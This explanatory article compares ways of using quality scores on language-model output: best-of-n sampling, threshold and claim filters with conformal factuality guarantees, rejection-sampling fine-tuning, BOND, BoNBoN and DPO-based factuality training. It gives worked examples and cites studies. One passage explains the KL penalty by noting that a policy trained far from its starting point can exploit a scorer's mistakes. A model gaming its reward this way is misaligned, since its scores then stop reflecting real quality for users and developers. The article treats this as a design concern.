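# Using quality scores to train a language model or to filter its outputs: best-of-n sampling, rejection sampling and reinforcement learning compared

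## Quality scores and the points at which they can be used

A language model can give many answers of varying quality to the same prompt. Developers often build a second system, a scorer, that rates an answer's quality with a number. They can leave the model unchanged and use the score on finished answers to return the best of several, cut weak statements, or withhold an answer. They can also train the model on the score so that it produces good answers more often.

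Both uses depend on how closely the score tracks true quality, meaning whatever the scorer's designers want to measure, such as helpfulness or factual accuracy. Researchers can't measure true quality directly, so they estimate it with human raters or with a stronger check independent of the scorer.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step its network computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, until it draws a token that ends the answer. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given the prompt and the tokens before it. A three-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has probability 0.36.

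The *Definitions* appendix of Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book, a textbook on training with human feedback, uses "policy" for a model's probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The base model is the policy before it is trained on the scorer in question, though it may well have had other training. Answers are drawn at random, so ten requests with the same prompt can produce ten different answers, and a setting called temperature controls how much they vary. Every method that relies on the model's own samples needs this variety, because a scorer cannot pick out a good answer that the model never produces.

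### Types of scorer

Reward models are the usual scorers in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method behind most chat assistants. Human raters see two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. As Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, describes, developers then take a language model, attach a small output layer that turns its final internal state into a single number r, and fit the whole to the raters' choices. The fit assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

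σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of two gives 88%.

This formula uses only the gap between two scores. Adding ten points to every answer to one prompt would leave the fit unchanged, so the comparisons don't put scores for different prompts on a common scale. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, conclude that one must either normalize the scores or read them only as rankings. The lack of a common scale doesn't matter when a developer ranks several answers to one prompt, but it makes it harder to set a single cut-off for all prompts, because a score of 0.6 may mean something different for each one.

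Some reward models are trained to predict correctness instead of preference. An outcome reward model estimates, at each token, how likely the solution is to reach the correct answer, while a process reward model scores each step of the reasoning.

An entailment model estimates whether a source text implies a statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. Researchers used these models to check summaries against their source documents before applying them to open-ended answers. The model needs a source text, and its estimate can only be as good as that text.

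A probe is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum, that researchers fit to a model's activations, the internal numbers that the network computes as it processes text. Given enough examples of true and false statements, a probe may learn to predict from the activations alone whether the model is writing a true statement or a false one. Its arithmetic is much like that of a reward model's output layer, but training a probe leaves the network unchanged, while training a reward model usually adjusts the entire network.

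### Checking an answer claim by claim

All of these can give one number for a whole answer, but long answers are rarely all true or all false. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT's sentences contained an average of 4.4 pieces of information, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported pieces. Their metric splits an answer into atomic facts, which are short statements with one piece of information each, and calculates the share that a knowledge source supports.

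FActScore assumes that whether the source supports a fact is beyond debate, that all facts count equally, and that the entries in the source neither conflict nor overlap. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, makes the same assumptions. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because the assumptions hold reasonably well there. In a typical error, the search-based system PerplexityAI stated that the baseball player Eric Hacker was the International League's Pitcher of the Year, whereas Wikipedia listed him as Pitcher of the Week.

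Human annotators did the checking at first. Min and colleagues then automated it with a retrieval system and a language model, and came within 2% of the human-derived scores. The 2% applies to a model's average score over many biographies, where accepting a false claim and rejecting a true one can cancel out. Deleting individual claims is more demanding because each verdict has to be right.

Later checkers covered more than biographies. SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) extracts claims much as FActScore does, rewrites them to replace vague references such as "he" or "the film", discards those it rates irrelevant, and looks up the rest with Google Search. This description comes from *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), which objects that the relevance check discards some verifiable claims and that SAFE still extracts content nobody could verify, such as "I am 1000% better".

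VeriScore, an alternative to SAFE, extracts only verifiable claims. Each claim describes one event or state, with the places, dates and other details that identify it. The extractor also reads neighbouring sentences so that each claim makes sense on its own. VeriScore then uses the claim as a search query, and a language model compares it with up to ten search results. Three raters compared the two systems' claim lists, with instructions to pick the one with the least unverifiable content, and favoured SAFE in only 26 of 360 judgments. VeriScore was designed to leave out such content, so the result shows that it meets this goal, but not that its final scores are more accurate.

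*Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore, with GPT-5 as the underlying model. VeriScore is slow because it runs many searches, and *VeriFastScore* (2025) offers a faster version.

In these systems, an "unsupported" claim may still be true. When Song and colleagues had people label 320 claims against the search results, 55% were supported, under 3% were contradicted, and the evidence for the remaining 42% was inconclusive. VeriScore puts contradicted and inconclusive claims in one category, so a true but obscure claim lowers an answer's score as much as an invented one.

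### Factual precision, recall and answer rate

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, give the formulas in compact form. Let T be the number of claims in an answer and S the number that the evidence supports. Then

- factual precision is P = S / T;
- recall at K claims is R_K = min(1, S / K), where K is the number of supported claims that earns full marks for coverage;
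- F1@K is the harmonic mean of the two, 2·P·R_K / (P + R_K), or zero if S is zero.

Consider this short biography: "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1912. She died in Paris in 1934." Broken into atomic facts, it looks like this:

| Atomic fact | Supported? |
|---|---|
| Curie was born in Warsaw | yes |
| She was born in 1867 | yes |
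| She won the Nobel Prize in Physics | yes |
| She won it in 1903 | yes |
| She won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry | yes |
| She won it in 1912 | no (1911) |
| She died in Paris | no (Passy, in the French Alps) |
| She died in 1934 | yes |

Here S = 6 and T = 8, so precision is 0.75. With K = 10, recall is 0.6 and F1@10 is 0.67. Deleting the two false claims raises precision to 1 and F1@10 to 0.75. Deleting everything except the birthplace also gives a precision of 1, but F1@10 drops to 0.18 because the formula includes recall to penalize answers that leave out so much.

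The scores depend on how the text is split into claims and on the value of K. VeriScore keeps the date and place in each claim and counts the whole claim as unsupported if any part is unsupported. Under this rule the Curie biography has four claims, of which only those about her birth and the physics prize are supported, so precision falls from 0.75 to 0.5. The value of K matters just as much. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims that the tested models produce in a given domain, *Only Say What You Know* uses the median number of supported claims, and *FactAlign* (2024) reports F1@100. At K = 100 the atomic-fact version of the biography scores 0.11. F1 scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the claim splitter and K are the same. Amatya and colleagues point out that none of the three metrics measures whether a supported claim is relevant to the question.

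Precision also leaves out the questions that a system declines, so the answer rate is needed to measure the share it answers. In Min and colleagues' biography test, InstructGPT answered 99.5% of the prompts with a FActScore of 42.5%, and ChatGPT answered 85.8% with a score of 58.3%. Some of ChatGPT's lead may come from declining the people it knew least about, but it is impossible to tell how much from precision alone. For short factual questions, researchers usually sort answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted, which makes the answer rate easy to calculate.

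### Where a score can enter

A developer with a working scorer can apply it at several points in a model's life:

- Before training, the score can decide which examples go into the data. *Improving Large Vision and Language Models by Learning from a Panel of Peers* (2025) collects answers from several models and builds pairs of a better and a worse answer for training. An answer qualifies as the better one only if it scores at least 0.85.
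- The model can generate answers to a set of prompts, and the developer can keep the high-scoring ones and train the model to imitate them. This is rejection-sampling fine-tuning.
- In reinforcement learning (RL) the score is the reward. The model answers, the scorer rates the answer, and the training algorithm raises the probability of high-scoring answers and lowers that of low-scoring ones. One factuality method that Amatya and colleagues examine, FactGRPO, builds its reward around S / (1 + T), which is precision with a 1 added so that an answer without claims does not cause a division by zero.
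- After training, the score can act on finished answers. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score. A threshold filter withholds an answer whose score falls below a set value. A claim filter removes the single claims that score too low and keeps the rest.

Only the filters and best-of-n sampling do not change the model's parameters. A developer can use scores at more than one point, for example by training a model on a score and then filtering its answers with the same score or a different one.

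### What "rejection sampling" refers to

Papers use the name "rejection sampling" for several of the procedures just listed and for an older statistical method. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) credits the general idea to John von Neumann in 1951. The older method samples from a distribution p that is hard to sample directly, using a distribution q that is easy to sample. One finds a constant M such that p(y) never exceeds M·q(y), draws y from q, and accepts it with probability p(y) / (M·q(y)). The accepted draws then follow p exactly.

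*Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2023) applies rejection sampling to language models. The model generates candidate answers, and each is kept with probability exp((r − r_max) / β), where r is the answer's score and r_max is the highest score among the candidates. The top-scoring candidate is always kept, and lower-scoring ones are kept less often. A smaller β makes the selection stricter.

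Most papers on language models use "rejection sampling" for something simpler, with no random acceptance step. *WebGPT* (2021), on OpenAI's system for answering questions with a web browser, uses "rejection sampling (best-of-n)" for picking the top answer and returning it to the user. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, uses "Rejection Sampling fine-tuning" for picking the top answer and then updating the model on it. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes that the RAFT algorithm goes by the same name. In the panel-of-peers work, "rejection sampling" refers to the cut-off at 0.85, and best-of-n is a separate, "inference-only" method.

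In *Rejection Sampling*, another chapter of his textbook, Lambert distinguishes rejection sampling, which ends in fine-tuning, from best-of-n sampling, which does not change the model. Yet the same chapter lists WebGPT among the works that use rejection sampling. Readers who see the term therefore have to check whether anyone trained a model on the selected answers.

### A question with three answers, and KL divergence

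A very small example makes it possible to compare the methods by hand. Suppose that a question has only three possible answers.

| Answer | Probability under the base model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A: correct | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| B: wrong but plausible | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| C: "I don't know" | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The base model's average score is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.64. It answers 80% of the time, and 37.5% of those answers are correct. The scorer correctly ranks A highest, but it also ranks B above C, which is an error to anyone who prefers "I don't know" to a convincing falsehood.

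Any use of the score shifts these probabilities, and KL divergence (short for Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far. For two distributions P and Q over the same answers,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · ln(P(y) / Q(y)),

where the sum runs over all answers y. In words: take answers drawn from P, work out for each how many times likelier it is under P than under Q, and average the logarithms of those ratios. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The result is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

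When the divergence is used to measure how far a method has moved the outputs, P is the changed distribution and Q is the base model. A policy that always gives answer A has moved ln(1 / 0.3) = 1.20 nats. A policy that never gives C, but keeps A and B in their old proportion, makes each of them 1.25 times as likely and has moved only ln(1.25) = 0.22 nats. Swapping P and Q can change the result. For the always-A policy, the divergence would become infinite, because the base model gives answers that the policy never gives.

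In RL, the KL divergence usually appears as a penalty. The objective that Liu and colleagues describe is the average score minus τ times the KL divergence from a reference policy, typically the model before RL. Developers choose τ. With τ = 0.1, the always-A policy earns 0.8 − 0.12 = 0.68, which beats the base model's 0.64. With τ = 0.2, it earns 0.56, which is worse than the base model. Developers include the penalty because the scorer may be wrong, and a policy far from its starting point has had more opportunity to exploit the scorer's mistakes. Best-of-n sampling changes no parameters, but the answers it returns also follow a distribution, so, as Lambert notes, its KL divergence can be measured in the same way.

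## The case for filtering finished outputs

Best-of-n sampling may give the user a better answer than a single sample would. A threshold filter gives the user either the model's answer or a refusal, and a claim filter gives a shortened answer.

### Best-of-n sampling

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes the standard procedure, in which the model generates n answers independently. The user sees only the highest-scoring answer, complete and unedited.

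In the earlier question with three possible answers, A (correct) has probability 0.3, B (wrong) 0.5 and "I don't know" 0.2, and the scorer ranks them in that order. Best-of-n sampling returns A if at least one of the n draws is A. All n draws miss A with probability 0.7^n, so the user gets A with probability 1 − 0.7^n. The user gets "I don't know" only if every draw is "I don't know", which has probability 0.2^n, and gets B with the remaining probability, 0.7^n − 0.2^n.

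| n | A: correct | B: wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| 2 | 51% | 45% | 4% |
| 4 | 76% | 24% | under 1% |
| 8 | 94% | 6% | under 1% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 0.3% | under 1% |

With two draws, most of the gain comes from fewer "I don't know" answers, and the user still gets the wrong answer 45% of the time. With four or more draws, the user almost never sees "I don't know", because this scorer ranks it last.

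Each extra draw helps less than the one before, because it only matters if all the earlier draws were wrong. The second draw adds 21 percentage points to the chance of a correct answer, the fifth adds 7, and the seventeenth adds 0.1.

If the model produces a correct answer with probability p, at least one of n draws is correct with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. This is zero for every n if p is zero, and a very small p requires a very large n. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling* puts the requirement at more than 1/p draws, which is a low estimate. If p is 0.001, 1,000 draws include a correct answer only 63% of the time, and reaching 95% takes about 3,000.

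The same paper proposes a less extreme version of best-of-n, which picks among the n answers at random with probabilities proportional to exp(r / λ), where r is the score. If the two draws are A and B and λ is 0.1, it returns A 88% of the time. Raising λ makes the outputs more like those of the base model.

### Threshold filters

A threshold filter needs the model to generate only one answer. If that answer's score is too low, the system tells the user that it can't answer. DeepMind's question-answering system GopherCite could decline questions this way.

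Suppose that a model answers 100 questions, 60 of them correctly, and that its scorer is useful but imperfect. Raising the cut-off might have these effects:

| Cut-off | Questions answered | Correct answers shown | Share correct | Correct answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100 | 60 | 60% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 57 | 71% | 3 |
| 0.7 | 60 | 48 | 80% | 12 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 27 | 90% | 33 |

The first cut-off withholds 17 wrong answers and only 3 right ones. Raising the cut-off from 0.7 to 0.9 withholds another 9 wrong answers but also 21 right ones. How quickly this trade-off worsens depends on the scorer. If its scores were unrelated to correctness, about 60% of the answers would be correct at every cut-off, and the filter would only reduce the number of questions answered.

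A developer can combine the two methods. In the three-answer example, a cut-off of 0.7 with a single draw gives the user the correct answer 30% of the time and a refusal 70% of the time. Drawing four answers and applying the same cut-off to the highest-scoring one raises the rate of correct answers to 76% and lowers the rate of refusals to 24%. The user never sees the wrong answer, because its score of 0.6 is below the cut-off.

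Choosing a cut-off is difficult because reward model scores have no common scale across prompts, and confidence scores have none across models. *APTInvestBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that investigate cyberattacks, tests the effect of discarding every claim with a confidence below 0.9. GPT-6 Astra kept 99.3% of its original citation coverage, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 46.4%, so the same confidence score clearly means different things for different systems. The test doesn't measure whether the discarded claims were false, so it can't show which model's confidence was the better guide.

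### Claim filters and conformal factuality

A claim filter deletes the low-scoring claims, then merges the rest into readable text, usually with a language model. If no claim passes, the user receives nothing.

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, found a way to choose the cut-off so that it comes with a stated error rate. Their method, conformal factuality, borrows from conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses a set of labelled examples to control how often a system is wrong. It works as follows:

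1. Collect m questions, let the model answer them, split the answers into claims and score the claims.
2. Have people label every claim true or false.
3. For each answer, note the score of its highest-scoring false claim. Any cut-off above this value would have removed all the false claims from that answer.
4. Choose a tolerated error rate α, sort the m values, and take the k-th smallest as the cut-off, where k is (m + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
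5. For a new question, keep only the claims that score above the cut-off.

Suppose the highest-scoring false claims in nine labelled answers have scores of 0.20, 0.35, 0.40, 0.48, 0.55, 0.61, 0.70, 0.82 and 0.95. For an error rate of 20%, k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the cut-off is the eighth-smallest score, 0.82. If the new question is of the same kind as the other nine, the unknown score of its answer's highest-scoring false claim is equally likely to take any of the ten places when ranked with the other nine scores. It therefore has an 80% chance of being no higher than the eighth-smallest of those nine, in which case the filter removes that claim and every other false one.

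This argument requires the calibration questions and the new question to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Random draws from a single pool of questions meet this condition. By the theorem, the filtered answer is then free of false claims with a probability of at least 1 − α, and usually no more than 1/(m + 1) above that. The scorer doesn't have to be good, and no knowledge of how the model works is needed.

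A lower target error rate requires more labelled answers. With nine labelled answers and a target of 5%, k would be 10, but there are only nine values, so the filter would have to delete everything. A 5% target requires at least 19 labelled answers.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, with 50 hand-labelled answers from each of three datasets. Their best practical scorer rated each claim by how many of five additional answers to the same question repeated it. On biographies, the share of answers without a false claim rose from about 25% to about 80%, and the filter kept about half the claims. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the share rose by about 15 percentage points, and the filter removed a quarter of the claims. On mathematics problems the gain was similar, and the filter removed only about 10% of the claims. In a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael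 Valpy, it deleted his date and place of birth and three award nominations but kept the outline of his career.

### How far the guarantee reaches

The guarantee is an average over questions, so the error rate can be higher for some topics than for others. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) tested thousands of biographies and found that the filtered answers contained errors more often when few people had viewed the subject's Wikipedia page. Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, found the same problem in medicine. With a target of 80%, the original method reached 84% on the answers least likely to contain false claims and 73% on those most likely to, whereas users would presumably want the higher rate on the riskier answers. Both teams fix this by letting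 the cut-off depend on the type of question, which requires enough labelled examples of each type.

Exchangeability is harder to maintain. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, set the cut-off using claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to answers from a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. Factuality could then fall below the target, most of all in mathematics. It also fell sharply when they replaced some of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. Adding such false claims to the calibration data restored factuality to the target, but left many more answers empty. Noh and colleagues calibrated their method on easy medical questions and tested it on hard ones, where it achieved between 65% and 77%, depending on the group, against a target of 80%. Reweighting the calibration data to resemble the test questions raised this to between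 75% and 84%.

These failures matter because users' questions and models both change over time. A developer who calibrates a filter for a commercial model has to recalibrate it when the provider updates the model.

Even when it holds, the guarantee has two limits. It treats each claim separately, so the filter may remove one step in a chain of reasoning and keep another that depends on it. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method to reasoning to address this problem. The guarantee also counts an answer as a failure if even one claim among thirty is false. *IntroConformal* (2026), which deals with image descriptions, instead limits the expected share of false claims among those that remain. This guarantee is weaker, but it does not force the filter to delete a long answer because it might contain a single mistake.

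### How much text survives

An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as a success. A filter could therefore meet any target by deleting everything, and in several recent experiments filters deleted nearly everything.

Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, tested claim filtering on systems that search Wikipedia before they answer. With a 95% target, they obtained these results:

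| Model | Question set | Questions still answered | Claims kept | Remaining answers fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | HotpotQA | 36% | 24% | 95% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Natural Questions | 17% | 11% | 89% |
| GPT-6 Luna | TriviaQA | 51% | 43% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HotpotQA | 39% | 27% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Natural Questions | 21% | 12% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 60% | 39% | 95% |

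Without the filter, about 65 out of 100 answers from GPT-6 Luna on Natural Questions were fully supported, and 35 contained at least one unsupported claim. With the filter, 83 questions got no answer, 15 got a fully supported answer and 2 got an answer with an unsupported claim. The formal definition counts unanswered questions as successes, so the success rate is 98%, but the filter entirely removed at least 50 of the 65 fully supported answers.

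An earlier experiment by Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, had much the same outcome. The formal success rate rose from 56–76% to about 96%, and 4–31% of the claims remained.

Filtering may be able to do better than these figures suggest. Each test used only 60 questions, 30 of them for calibration. With 30 values and a 95% target, k is 30, so the most confident false claim in the calibration set sets the cut-off for every question. The scorer was also crude. It measured how similar a claim was to the retrieved passages, and a sentence with the wrong year can be very similar to one with the right year. Each model also judged whether its own claims were supported.

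Better scorers let a filter keep more text. Cherian and colleagues combined four scores to keep as many claims as possible, and retention on medical questions rose from 24% to 39% with a 90% target. Noh and colleagues averaged the ratings of three language models and changed the rule for keeping claims. They sorted claims by estimated probability of being true, highest first, and kept adding them while the product of the probabilities stayed above a cut-off. Probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.80 give running products of 0.99, 0.96, 0.91 and 0.73, so a cut-off of 0.9 keeps the first three claims. They report that, with a 90% target, their method kept 50% of the claims in medical answers and 25% in biographies, compared with 31% and 11% for Cherian and colleagues' method and 2% and 1% for the original method.

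The comparison comes from the paper that introduced the better-performing method, and its figures for the original method are hard to reconcile with Mohri and Hashimoto's. At an 80% target, one paper reports that about half the claims in biographies survived and the other reports 2%. Both figures could be right, because the papers used different answers and labels, but retention on one dataset is clearly a poor guide to retention on another. On a third dataset, of questions written by experts, the new method kept only 15% of the claims at the 90% target, compared with 13% for the original.

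Another option is to lower the guaranteed level of correctness. Cherian and colleagues' system chooses the level for each question so that about 70% of the claims survive, and reports it to the user. When GPT-3.5-Turbo was asked how often a shingles vaccine is required, the original method, set to a level of 90%, deleted almost all of the answer. Cherian and colleagues' system lowered the level to 63% and kept nearly all of the text. Noh and colleagues object that an error rate that varies between questions is unsuitable for medicine or law. A doctor might well prefer a full answer marked "63%" to one with almost everything deleted, but only if the system reports that number accurately.

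### What filtering offers a developer

The most practical argument for filters is that they work without training the model that writes the answers. Mohri and Hashimoto's method needs only the text that a model returns, so it works with closed models, which outsiders can use but not modify. Best-of-n sampling also works with closed models, unless its scorer needs more than the text. A probe, for example, reads the model's activations, which a closed model doesn't expose.

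The developer can also replace the scorer at any time. Mohri and Hashimoto's theorem holds for any scoring function, and Cherian and colleagues describe their filter as a wrapper that can use new scores as researchers find them. After replacing the scorer, the developer has to recompute the cut-off but can reuse the labelled claims if the answers still come from the same model. The new scorer can be small. Chen and colleagues found that small entailment models matched or beat language models that rated the claims, and that a rater with 0.6 billion parameters did as well as one with 32 billion.

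Filtering doesn't change any of the model's parameters, so it leaves the model's other abilities intact. Training on a factuality score might affect how the model writes fiction or code, whereas a filter only affects the answers that pass through it. A hospital could use the same model with a strict cut-off for questions about doses, a looser one for general advice and none for drafting letters. The developer still has to decide where to apply the filter, because one that removes unsupported claims would delete most of a short story.

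### Whether filtering only discards

The obvious objection to filtering is that it can't add anything to an output. Chen and colleagues raise this objection to conformal filtering, which can remove false statements but can't otherwise make an answer more accurate or useful. In the Curie biography, a claim filter can delete the false statement that she won the chemistry prize in 1912, but it can't supply the correct year, 1911.

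The objection is correct for threshold and claim filters applied to a single answer. It is less convincing against best-of-n sampling, which discards drafts rather than parts of the answer. In the three-answer example, a single draw gives the correct answer only 30% of the time. Four draws and a sound scorer raise this to 76%, so the user gets correct information that a single draw would usually have missed. Mohri and Hashimoto's results are indirect evidence that real models can often produce correct information that a single draw misses. Their scorer had no source of facts other than GPT-4 itself, yet it separated many true claims from false ones by counting which claims recurred in five more answers. Together, the model's answers contained information about what was true that a single answer did not reveal.

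The reply fails when the model makes the same mistake in every draw, because best-of-n sampling then has nothing better to choose. A scorer that counts repetitions will also rate that mistake highly. The reply fails too when the scorer rates the wrong answer higher than the right one. If the scores of A and B were swapped, the highest-scoring of four draws would be wrong 94% of the time, compared with 50% for a single draw.

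A model's accuracy on the first draw does not show how much selection could help. Suppose a model answers 30% of questions correctly. If it has a 30% chance on every question, best-of-4 sampling with a perfect scorer raises its accuracy to 76%. If it always gets the same 30% of questions right and the others wrong, drawing more answers does not raise its accuracy, and the developer would do better to use a threshold filter and decline the other questions. To find out where a model falls between these cases, a developer can draw several answers to questions with known solutions and count how often at least one is correct, which is the highest accuracy best-of-n sampling can reach with that many answers.

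## The case for fine-tuning on selected outputs

Best-of-n sampling requires n answers every time a user asks a question. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning moves the extra work into training. The developer generates and scores many answers in advance, then trains the model to produce the good ones on the first attempt. After training, the system generates one answer per question and needs no scorer, so users don't have to wait for a slow one, such as a checker that runs a web search for every claim.

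### Sample, score, keep, imitate, repeat

Lambert calls this one of the most widely used and least documented methods of its kind. There is no standard recipe, but most versions follow these steps:

1. Choose a scorer and a set of prompts. Developers often reuse prompts from an earlier stage of training, which can cause some overfitting.
2. Sample several answers to each prompt from the current model.
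3. Score them.
4. Keep the best ones.
5. Train the model to imitate the kept answers, by raising the probability of each of their tokens.
6. If further improvement seems possible, return to step 2 with the new model.

Step 5 is ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which developers also use to train models on answers written by people.

The rule for keeping answers affects which prompts the model is trained on. Suppose that three answers to one prompt score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and three answers to another score 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. Keeping the best answer to each prompt gives one training example for each, while keeping the best two answers overall gives two for the first prompt and none for the second. The second prompt's answers may score lower because the prompt is harder, or because the reward model gives lower scores to answers of that type.

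Lambert suggests training a control model on answers picked at random from the same samples. If the model trained on high-scoring answers does no better, selecting by score did not help.

STaR (2022), an early form of the method, kept a model's written reasoning when it led to the correct answer. RAFT and ReST (both 2023) selected answers with a reward model, as Meta did for Llama 2 that year. RAFT is still used as a simple alternative to RL. *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026) describes it as ranking several answers to each prompt and selecting the top one.

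### What repeated rounds could achieve

In the three-answer example, best-of-4 sampling raises the probability of the correct answer, A, from 0.3 to 0.76. A model that learned to imitate best-of-4 perfectly would reach 0.76 with a single draw. In a second round, the developer draws four answers from this new model. The probability that none of the four is A is 0.24⁴ ≈ 0.003, so a model that learned to imitate the best of them perfectly would answer correctly with probability 0.997. Best-of-16 sampling from the base model gives the same probability.

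This holds for any scorer and any number of rounds. Let F(s) be the probability that a single draw scores s or less. The best of n draws scores s or less only if all n do, which has probability F(s)ⁿ. After one perfect round, a single draw from the new model scores s or less with that same probability, and the next round raises it to the power n again. After k rounds, the probability is F(s) to the power n^k, the same as for best-of-n^k sampling from the base model. Five perfect rounds of best-of-4 would therefore equal best-of-1,024, although the developer draws only four answers per prompt in each round.

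Real training falls short of this because the model imitates the selected outputs imperfectly, and the shortfall accumulates over rounds. If each round moves the model only halfway from its old probabilities to those of best-of-4, the first round raises the probability of A from 0.3 to 0.53 and the second raises it to 0.74, slightly below the 0.76 that one perfect round would achieve.

A fine-tuned model also falls short of best-of-4 sampling on new questions, because best-of-4 sampling applies the scorer to the user's actual question, while the fine-tuned model has only what it learned from other questions. In mathematics, the kept answers may teach habits that carry over to new problems, such as writing out each step. Facts carry over less well, since learning that Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911 doesn't teach a model when anyone else won it. Training on many such examples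 might still teach the model to leave out dates that it would probably get wrong.

### Imitating best-of-n more closely

In *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) sampled eight answers to each dialogue or summarization prompt from Pythia-2.8b, a small open model, and trained the model to imitate the best one. With unlimited data, the model would learn the best-of-8 distribution, but in practice it barely improved.

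Their own method, BoNBoN, also uses the worst of the n answers. Write w for the better answer, l for the worse, π for the model in training and π₀ for the model before training. The quantity

G = ln(π(w) / π(l)) − ln(π₀(w) / π₀(l))

measures how far training has shifted the odds in favour of w. Under best-of-n sampling, the average value of G for the best and worst answers is (n − 1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)), provided that the model rarely gives the same answer twice. This is 5.5 for n = 4 and about 18 for n = 8. BoNBoN trains the model to bring G close to this value.

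Controlling G alone isn't enough, because training can increase G by making both answers less likely, as long as the worse one loses more. The lost probability has to go to other answers, and in the experiments it tended to go to very long ones. BoNBoN prevents this by combining the target for G with plain imitation of the best answer.

The combination worked much better than either part alone. In dialogue, answers from the BoNBoN model beat those of the starting model about 85% of the time, close to the 8/9 (89%) expected of best-of-8 sampling itself. Other preference-training methods reached similar win rates only with much longer answers, in some cases nearly twice as long. However, the reward model that ranked the training answers also scored the results. The experiment therefore measures how well each method learned to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, and doesn't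 establish that people would prefer them.

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) pursues the same goal with a different method. Imitation minimizes KL(best-of-n ‖ model), which is an average over the answers that best-of-n sampling returns. This divergence is large if the model rarely gives one of those answers, but it increases only slightly if the model also gives answers that best-of-n would almost never return. In the three-answer example, best-of-4 returns A, B and "I don't know" with probabilities of 76%, 24% and 0.2%. If a trained model gives them with probabilities of 70%, 22% and 8%, KL(best-of-n ‖ model) is only 0.08 nats. The reverse, KL(model ‖ best-of-n), is 0.24 nats, because it weights "I don't know" by the model's 8% instead of best-of-4's 0.2%.

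BOND minimizes a weighted sum of the two. The practical version keeps a slowly updated copy of the model, called the anchor. For each prompt, it draws two answers from the anchor and one from the model. It trains the model to imitate the better of the anchor's answers, and penalizes the model's own answer if it scores below both. The anchor then moves slightly towards the model, so later pairs come from a better source. The penalty is a form of RL, so BOND combines RL with fine-tuning on selected outputs.

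In a summarization test, the mixed objective raised scores about as much as the reverse divergence alone, while pure imitation raised them less. Google used BOND to train several of its open models, including Gemma 1.1. On Gemma 7B, BOND achieved higher scores at a given KL divergence than a standard RL algorithm did with any of the four penalty strengths Sessa and colleagues tried.

### Preference pairs ranked by factuality

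Direct preference optimization (DPO) also trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer, and it is simpler than most RL algorithms. It minimizes −ln σ(β·G), where σ is the logistic function, β is a constant that limits how far the model moves, and G is the increase since the start of training in the log of the ratio of the better answer's probability to the worse one's. G starts at zero, so the loss starts at ln 2, or 0.69, and it falls as the better answer becomes more likely relative to the worse one. DPO needs no separate reward model and no new samples during training, so the developer can prepare all the pairs in advance.

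Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, used DPO with factuality scores in a method called FactTune. They drew ten biographies of each of 296 people from Llama-1-7B and scored each biography by the share of its claims that Wikipedia supported. They then formed every possible pair of biographies of the same person, which gave 45 pairs per person and about 13,000 in all, minus ties. They built a similar set from answers to medical questions.

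A second version needs no reference text. It turns each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", samples 20 answers, and scores the claim by the share that agree with the most common answer. Like any scorer that counts repetitions, it can give a high score to a mistake the model makes consistently.

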